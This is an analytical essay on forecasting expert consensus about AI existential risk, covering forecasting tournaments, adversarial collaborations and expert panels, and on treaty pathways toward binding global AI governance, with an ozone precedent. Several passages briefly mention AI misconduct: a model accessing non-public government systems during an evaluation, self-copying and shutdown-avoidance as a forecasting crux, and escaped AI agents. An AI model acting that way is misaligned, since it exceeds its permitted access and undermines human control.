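The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which researchers in Australia developed in the 2010s, is meant to give panellists better reasons for changing their estimates. Each person first looks into the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. Everyone then sees the anonymised answers and discusses them, while a facilitator draws out the reasons for the differences. Each person then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

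Suppose the panellist who answered 50% in the example above had just interviewed 30 leading researchers, and 15 of them had passed. In the simplest form of Delphi, her colleagues would never learn this, and she would be under pressure to abandon the best evidence anyone had. IDEA would let her explain it, and her colleagues could ask how she chose the 30 and move their estimates towards hers if her answer convinced them.

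IDEA also doesn't require agreement. The organiser can average the second estimates however far apart they are, and so is less tempted to prolong the discussion until the dissenters give in. This makes any convergence more informative. But a fluent speaker with a bad argument can still mislead the group, and discussion can't supply evidence that nobody has.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

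In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a process similar to IDEA on a much larger scale, with money at stake. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and included 80 experts, 32 of them on AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they looked at another team's reasoning before making their last forecasts.

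The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. It could not wait until 2100 to pay people for their forecasts about extinction, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, a method set out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022). This method rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say, which gives them a reason to understand the other side but not to agree with it.

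| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

After the debate, the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. "Few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers had expected the two groups to converge. Avital Morris, who wrote about the tournament's lessons with the institute, reported that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that divided them most.

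The poor quality of the debate may be part of the reason. Participants later complained that it took place in written comment threads, that replies could take more than a week, and that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. They had 59 questions to get through. One superforecaster thought the useful discussion of each had ended after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The experts and superforecasters met only after the early rounds, when many were already tired.

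The experts also dropped out at a higher rate than the superforecasters (51% compared with 19%), which left roughly 39 of the 80 experts. If mostly sceptics quit, this would have helped keep the experts' median high. The experts were also an unusual group to begin with, since about 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

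Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, proposed another explanation: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't live to be proved wrong. As evidence, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same people overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

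That last finding matters for forecasts of agreement among researchers, because most people who make them are worried about AI themselves. If they tend to overestimate how worried others are, their dates for agreement will be too early. The tendency can't be universal, since the worried readers who answered LessWrong's 2020 poll thought it unlikely that a majority would agree by 2030. But a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 40% should check their impression of ordinary researchers against a survey before using it.

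### Did events show who was right?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than forecast on three well-known tests, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts.

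The superforecasters' forecasts of AI risk depended partly on when they expected powerful AI, so if they expect it too late, they may also underestimate the risk of extinction. When the institute asked them to assume AGI or a similarly transformative system by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. That is still a third of what the experts gave without that assumption, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the superforecasters accepted much faster progress. The people who were more accurate on the resolved questions also did not hold systematically different views about long-term risk.

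The worried and unworried groups had agreed all along on many questions about the near future. If both groups expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show which group is right about 2100.

### Why did a closer argument fail too?

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people and AI risk as the only subject. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, and the "sceptical" ones were mostly superforecasters. They were asked to find cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the likelihood of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

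The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This narrowed the gap from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. The groups were so small that one or two people could account for a shift of that size.

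Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried, and different expectations for the years up to 2030 also explained little of the disagreement. The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030 and about how to reason when there is no precedent. The sceptics started from how rarely anything threatens the whole species and how slowly societies tend to change, while the concerned group started from what a system more capable than people would be able to do. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who wrote about the project, concluded that a lack of information can't be the cause, because so much new information and contrary opinion changed people's views so little.

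One of the best cruxes the 22 participants devised was whether an independent testing organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a finding that an AI system had these abilities could move people further.

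Bayes' rule helps explain why shared evidence has so little effect. If one person gives catastrophe a 20% chance and another gives it 0.1%, they might both see an incident that they agree is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each should then double their odds, which takes the first person to 33% and the second to 0.2%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 33. To bring the second person to 10%, the incident would have to be about 110 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe.

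Very few incidents are that informative. A break-in that a security engineer can blame on a badly configured test environment is not. If many machine learning researchers start with estimates as low as the sceptics' were, a warning shot of the kind Shah expected would have to be extraordinary to persuade them by evidence alone. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that most start much higher, which would make them easier to persuade than the superforecasters.

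The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group's median was only a third higher than the sceptics', compared with well over 100 times higher for catastrophe in this century. A 30% chance of harm over a thousand years gives nobody much reason to stop a training run this year, though a campaigner could cite it as evidence that even the sceptics accept the danger.

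Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the project in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", which seems fair. Better formats may exist, and the institute has proposed requiring each side to show it can state the other's argument before replying to it. But the participants already seem to have understood each other fairly well.

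### What an hour at Harvard did

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 changed their minds more readily. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

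The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate grew from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had heard little about the subject before. Some of that confidence was probably misplaced, since an hour is little time to learn the subject.

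The event also created a disagreement between newcomers to the subject and self-described experts. The two groups gave similar estimates beforehand, but afterwards the newcomers tended to give higher ones, because they had raised their estimates while the experts had hardly changed theirs. A persuasive event can therefore raise a group's average estimate and also increase disagreement within the group.

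These results are poor evidence about AI researchers. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the speaker, even though the surveys were anonymous. They answered the second survey right after the talk, so the study can't show whether any change in their views lasted. The paper reasonably presents the study as one of public engagement.

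The tournament's participants mostly had settled views and spent months hearing from opponents, while many in the Harvard audience were fairly new to the subject and heard mainly from one side. An ordinary machine learning researcher probably falls somewhere between these groups, with plenty of technical knowledge but no carefully worked-out view on extinction. Such a person might be quite easy to persuade, at least briefly.

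### A panel that returns to the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month and sometimes answer old ones again. The forecasts of AI disasters and release restrictions cited earlier come from LEAP. The panellists do not have to persuade each other, so LEAP can show how opinion changes when people only watch events.

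*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. For example, if one expert's forecast for an event centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years, the variance between them is 100 (ten squared), and so is the variance within each forecast. If they talked and both settled on 2050, the disagreement would vanish, but each would still be as unsure of the date as before, so consensus would remove only half of the total variance.

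The panel's experts and superforecasters have moved somewhat closer together on at least one question, how important AI will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results for the 264 people who answered both in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. They used a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level seven and electricity is at level eight. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, in about nine months.

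That is more convergence than the tournament achieved with prizes and millions of words of argument. The most likely reason is that AI kept improving and the superforecasters, who had underestimated it before, raised their forecasts. But the question is about how much AI will matter, and someone can expect AI to matter as much as electricity without fearing it. The averages also hide movement in both directions, as 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

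### When the panel itself is the test

In the same 2026 survey, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming the panellists do reach this agreement, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

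After accounting for the 20% chance of no agreement, the experts' forecast implies roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

The question is unusual because it uses a social milestone as a proxy for a technical one. The institute probably had little choice, since no single test covers every office job. But the forecast therefore includes the time it takes to convince the panellists. If a system met the definition in 2044 and half of the panel remained unconvinced for six years, the question would resolve in 2050. The panel's membership will also change before then, and a panel that recruited more enthusiasts could agree sooner even if the technology were the same.

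Forecasts about what a panel will say are also easy to misread. An earlier LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. This differs from a 23% chance that most of the panel will choose it, since a forecaster who is certain that 23% will choose "rapid" sees no chance of a majority doing so. The institute's report at first presented these expected shares as the probability of each scenario, and corrected this after readers objected.

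LEAP's forecasts suggest that its panel doesn't expect governments to wait for the panel to agree about AI before regulating it. The panel gives even odds of a safety restriction on an AI release by 2030, but doesn't reach even odds of agreeing that AGI exists until at least 20 years later. A restriction on one release is far less than a treaty, but the forecast is a reason to doubt that binding rules require a consensus about the technology first.

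### What can a panel predict about a whole field?

The panels are more useful for testing how far argument can change minds than for measuring how many researchers are worried now. Their results are discouraging for anyone who expects discussion to bring the field to agreement. The experts and superforecasters had more time, money and help than any ordinary researcher will have, but they barely changed their views. Shah also changed his forecast only slightly after reading his commenters' objections. A panel can't measure how many researchers are worried because its organisers choose the members and the members choose whether to stay. A random sample of conference authors would do that better.

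Ordinary researchers could still be easier to persuade. Many have never examined the arguments, and the Harvard newcomers show that people in that position can change their minds quickly. Ordinary researchers also hear about AI risk mostly from colleagues they respect and have to get along with, while the tournament's participants argued with strangers behind usernames. That should produce more conformity than the tournament did. A forecaster who only wants to know when half the field will agree has to count agreement that comes from conformity, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Such agreement would also be less stable, since people who adopted a view because their colleagues held it may drop it when their colleagues do.

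The panels therefore give little reason to expect the arguments alone to produce a majority by any particular date. People who have already thought hard about the risk will probably change their views in response to what AI systems do, while others could change theirs sooner and for much weaker reasons.

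## What would count as binding global governance of AI?

Governments can agree on binding global rules before researchers agree about AI risk, so the arrival of those rules needs a separate forecast. The phrase "global governance of AI" can mean anything from an annual conference, which already exists, to a treaty with inspectors, which no governments have begun to negotiate. A forecaster who doesn't define the phrase could therefore defend almost any forecast, including that global governance has already arrived or that it never will.

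### The stages of a treaty

A treaty usually goes through six stages:

1. Negotiation: states agree to write a binding text and bargain over its contents.
2. Adoption: the negotiators settle the final wording. The text then exists, but it binds nobody.
3. Signature: a government signals that it intends to join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it doesn't yet have to carry the treaty out.
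4. Ratification: the state formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. In the United States this requires two thirds of the senators present.
5. Entry into force: the treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it, once it has met a condition in the text, such as a minimum number of ratifications.
6. Verification: inspectors, monitoring equipment or written reports show whether the parties are keeping their promises. Some treaties have no such arrangement.

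The probability that a treaty on advanced AI will reach a given stage by 2035 is lower for each later stage.

| Event by 2035 | Chance, if the previous event happens | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations open | 60% | 60% |
| States adopt a text | 60% | 36% |
| The United States and China both sign | 50% | 18% |
| Both ratify | 60% | 11% |
| The treaty is in force | 90% | 10% |
| Verification is working | 50% | 5% |

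These invented numbers all describe one person's consistent view. A journalist could report it as a 60% chance of talks on an AI treaty or as a 5% chance of a treaty with verifiable compliance.

Countries can also sign a treaty long before it binds them. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 5 September 2024, the day it opened. The first ratification by any party came 20 months later, and the convention is still not in force. Someone who predicted in August 2024 that the United States would sign a binding AI treaty within weeks would have been right, even though no such treaty binds the country yet.

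The stages don't always come in order. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its stations already monitor for nuclear explosions.

### Five tests

A strict definition of binding global governance would require an agreement to pass five tests:

1. It is legally binding on states. Promises by companies don't count, and neither do joint statements.
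2. It is in force.
3. It includes the states where companies build the most capable systems, which at present means the United States and China.
4. It covers the development of those systems as well as their sale and use.
5. It has some means of verification or enforcement.

The incidents of 2026 show why the test about development belongs on the list. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A treaty that covered only the products a company sells would not have applied to that exercise.

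The treaty Scher proposed would pass all five tests if the United States and China joined it, but nothing that existed in late November 2026 passes them all.

| Instrument | Binds states? | In force? | Includes the US and China? | Covers development? | Verification or enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | No | No (the US has only signed) | Slightly | Weak |
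| EU AI Act | Yes, the 27 EU members | Yes | No, though it reaches their companies | Partly | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No treaty exists | Open to both | As a topic only | No |
| Decision on autonomous weapons | No | No treaty exists | Yes | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | No | No treaty exists | Yes | Perhaps, as a topic | No |
| White House accord | No | No treaty exists | American side only | By self-regulation | No |

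Neither the United States nor China is a party to the instruments that bind states or soon could, and the instruments that include both countries do not bind them.

### The two instruments with legal force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the European Union. Its AI convention obliges parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. The Council of Europe (2026), which keeps the convention's official records, announced that ratification on 15 May. Its log, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), shows that North Macedonia signed a week earlier. Only Albania has signed since.

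The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. At least three of the next four must therefore come from the 15 member states that have signed. Once these conditions are met, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If four suitable states all ratified on 10 December 2026, it would bind them from 1 April 2027.

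Even then, the convention would constrain AI developers very little. It largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, and each party can decide how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Two parties could therefore both comply and still impose quite different duties on the same company. A conference of the parties will read their reports but can't impose fines.

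The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its 2024 AI Act. The Act is by far the strongest instrument in the table. It binds all 27 member states and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission can fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American and Chinese companies must obey the Act to sell in the EU.

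The EU AI Act is a regional law. Its duties depend on a company putting a model on the European market, so a developer that trained a dangerous system in California and used it only internally might escape them. The Act also can't stop the American or Chinese government from building such a system itself. It could become global in effect if companies found it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere, but they could stop following them outside Europe if that changed.

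### Talks about talks

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in 2027. It is a forum for governments and has no power to make rules. Stokel-Walker reported that at the UN's AI summit the same week, the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Anja Kaspersen, of the engineering body IEEE, called the prospect of a treaty before the 2027 meeting "difficult", which seems an understatement.

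Governments are closer to a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without human control, but after 14 years of discussion they have not started to negotiate one. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, but the conference did not agree to a proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to open them.

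The conference's decision rule explains much of this. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Mother Jones reported that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed. The number of supporters was therefore a poor guide to whether the talks would produce a treaty, since any one of the three opponents could block it. Supporters might get a treaty fairly soon if they moved the talks to a forum that votes by majority, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join it.

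The decision also leaves open whether the eventual proposals will be binding, so the forecast "States agree on autonomous weapons rules in 2028" could come true without a treaty. Even a strong treaty on these weapons would fail the test about development, because it would not limit how anyone trains a general-purpose model.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited China's commerce ministry. Later that month, at a summit in Washington, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue it. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication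 channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House described the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence".

The incident channel is a sensible idea, but most of the details are missing. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that no public document set out who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without those rules, officials might learn of an escaped AI agent from the newspapers and have no information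 to share through the channel.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would bring AI development into the two countries' talks, although China's public summary did not list the subject. An exchange would still fall far short of requiring developers to follow those practices. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

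Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but that they had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said "major military actions". The narrower wording could exclude most decisions made in a war. The written statements from the talks don't resolve the difference, because none mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

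The separate round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. There is no clear public record that it took place, or of any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The voluntary White House accord that Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026 is even further from being a treaty. It binds no state, and no other government is part of it. An outside auditor might show that a company had broken its commitments, but a court could not enforce them. The accord could still change more in practice than the Council of Europe's convention, because it applies to companies that build some of the most capable systems and the convention barely affects those companies, but whether it does depends entirely on them.

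### The case for a strict definition

Under a loose definition, binding global governance of AI may already have arrived. Negotiators finished a binding AI treaty in 2024, and the United States signed it. If the definition requires a treaty in force, Iceland, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could meet it by ratifying this one, since the EU already has. The world's first binding AI treaty would then be in force without requiring any laboratory in California or Beijing to change anything.

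People who plan for advanced AI mostly want to know when something will stop a developer from building or running a dangerous system. Each of the five tests rules out a realistic way that an agreement could fail to do this. For example, if a treaty didn't include China, American companies would have a reason to demand an exemption. Countries would also have reason to suspect each other of cheating if the treaty had no way to verify compliance.

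But the strict definition would have excluded some of the best-known arms control agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a system of inspection, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never included India, Israel or Pakistan. Most people would call both binding global governance. A forecast that uses all five tests would also remain at "not yet" despite major progress, such as a treaty between the United States and China that lacked only inspectors.

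### Can informal agreements restrain states first?

Those who prefer a loose definition argue that a state can restrain itself without a treaty in force. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, an agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. Under a strict definition, those seven years would count as having no agreement.

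Informal agreements are also quicker. Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit, and both governments had announced it a week later. The convention on AI opened for signature more than two years ago but has not entered into force, and it is unclear when it will. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

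The US and Chinese militaries already have something like this at sea. They follow rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, set by a 2014 memorandum of understanding rather than a treaty. Officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review how each side had applied the rules that year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China cancelled these meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. The arrangement stopped working when a collision would have been most dangerous. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods if each side can protect its sensitive information.

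Also, not every informal agreement is a restraint. SALT II limited the number of missiles and bombers, whereas the incident channel sets no limits. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only let each side hear sooner about the other's accidents. That could prevent a war if, for example, an escaped AI agent shut down a hospital and the victims took it for a deliberate attack, but it would not prevent the agent from escaping. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear at present, though he still sees value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

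Under SALT II, each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to trust the other. AI agreements lack this advantage. The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, was in force but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining. These are only two cases, but they suggest that being able to check compliance may matter more than legal status. An informal US–China limit on training runs that both sides could verify would deserve more weight than a ratified treaty that nobody could verify. The understanding about military decisions has no legal force and no known means of verification, so for now it is weak evidence of restraint.

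A forecaster can avoid choosing between the definitions by giving several dates. One could be for any AI treaty in force, another for a treaty in force that binds both the United States and China, and another for an agreement that passes all five tests. A separate forecast could cover informal limits that both countries can verify. The convention could meet the first definition in 2027 without making any of the other outcomes much more likely.

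### Why does Washington object?

Trump says international rules would hold back a technology he considers almost entirely good. According to VOA, he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that it has some bad elements and needs watching. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation.

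He also objects because the United States is competing with China. After the September summit he said that the United States would not slow down, that it was leading China by at least a year, and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent makes a similar argument about security, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

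The argument from rivalry is the stronger one. A limit that applies equally to both countries hurts the leader more, because the leader gives up an advantage it already has, while the follower gives up only the hope of gaining one. This is a good reason to refuse a treaty that China could secretly break. But if the danger is losing control of the AI systems themselves, rivalry is a poor reason to refuse a treaty that both sides could verify, because a year's lead doesn't protect a country from its own model.

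China has replied that the two countries should work together. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing is also more willing than Washington to endorse the UN. It issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a UN role in it, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

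China gave up little by making these statements. It is behind in AI, so it has an obvious interest in rules that slow the leader, and it did not publicly offer to let anyone inspect its own laboratories. It has not signed the Council of Europe's convention either. Still, a future American government that wanted to negotiate could begin by asking China to write its stated position into a draft agreement.

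Guterres has kept asking for negotiations, most recently at Bridgetown, but he leaves office at the end of 2026. Other UN officials have more or less accepted that the United States won't agree. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible". An ITU official argued that international technical standards are the most practical place to start. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the work to turn it into a testing system.

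Standards are voluntary, but a company may need to meet them to win contracts or enter a market, and a government can later write them into law. American companies could therefore end up taking tests that Chinese engineers designed, even if their government rejects global rules. That would still not be binding global governance under any of the definitions above.

Trump mainly objects to rules that would limit American developers, since he has accepted an incident channel and, in principle, some guardrails. Informal agreements with China are therefore quite likely in the next two years, but American ratification of an AI treaty is very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. A president has to submit a treaty before the Senate can approve it, so even a Congress alarmed about AI could not ratify one on its own.

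## How long after experts raise an alarm does a treaty follow?

Experts have warned governments about other dangers, and some of those warnings led to treaties. Forecasters use these cases to estimate how long a treaty on advanced AI might take, and can also use them to test whether experts have to agree first. Ozone depletion, climate change and autonomous weapons are good cases to start with because they turned out differently.

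| Danger | Early warning from experts | First treaty | First treaty with binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1985 | 1987, after 13 years |
| Climate change | 1979 | 1992 | 1997, after 18 years, for rich countries only |
| Autonomous weapons | 2015 | None | None after 11 years |

These waits depend partly on which warning we count from. If we count from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's first report in 1990, the wait for binding limits on climate change was seven years instead of 18.

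### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. CFCs are stable enough to survive in the lower atmosphere and drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had argued a year earlier that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone for decades through a chain reaction.

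The first treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but contained no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. States adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did limit CFCs, on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline*.

The evidence was still weak when states signed the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described it to a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. At existing emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but most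 scientists regarded this "ozone hole" as an anomaly because it did not fit the models. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because their computers rejected readings so far outside the expected range.

Hard evidence came in March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, when an international panel reported that ozone had declined over much of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were to blame. States then tightened the treaty, expanding its list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. The protocol had set up expert panels to review the evidence at intervals, so its negotiators could start with modest limits and correct them later. Negotiators of an AI treaty could do the same.

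Benedick nevertheless told the senators that international scientific consensus had been "essential". He can be right, because the scientists shared an account of what was known and unknown before they agreed that CFCs were already thinning the ozone layer. About 150 of them, from several countries, had spent more than a year on an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, which gave the negotiators one body of data to work from. The International AI Safety Report gives governments something similar for AI. The ozone case suggests that such a report can be enough for a treaty, provided that a powerful government wants one.

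In the 1980s the United States did want a treaty. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Congress had held hearings within months of the 1974 paper. It dealt first with "nonessential" uses of CFCs, which had readily available substitutes, because restricting them cost little and made sense however the science turned out. That was fortunate, because the science became less certain for a while. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat might be smaller than people had thought, and some members of Congress used its report to argue against regulation.

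DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had a commercial reason to accept limits, since a ban would force its customers to buy replacements. It had identified the leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Around the time of the protocol, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. European producers wanted to keep their existing market, and their governments opposed controls. Benedick recalled finding an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company.

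Scholars disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation for every other government and company. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives more weight to companies and their technology. *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann 1998) argues that neither expert agreement nor corporate profit is a sufficient explanation. The influence of scientists is hard to separate from that of companies, because the threat of regulation encouraged companies to look for substitutes, and that threat would not have existed without the scientists.

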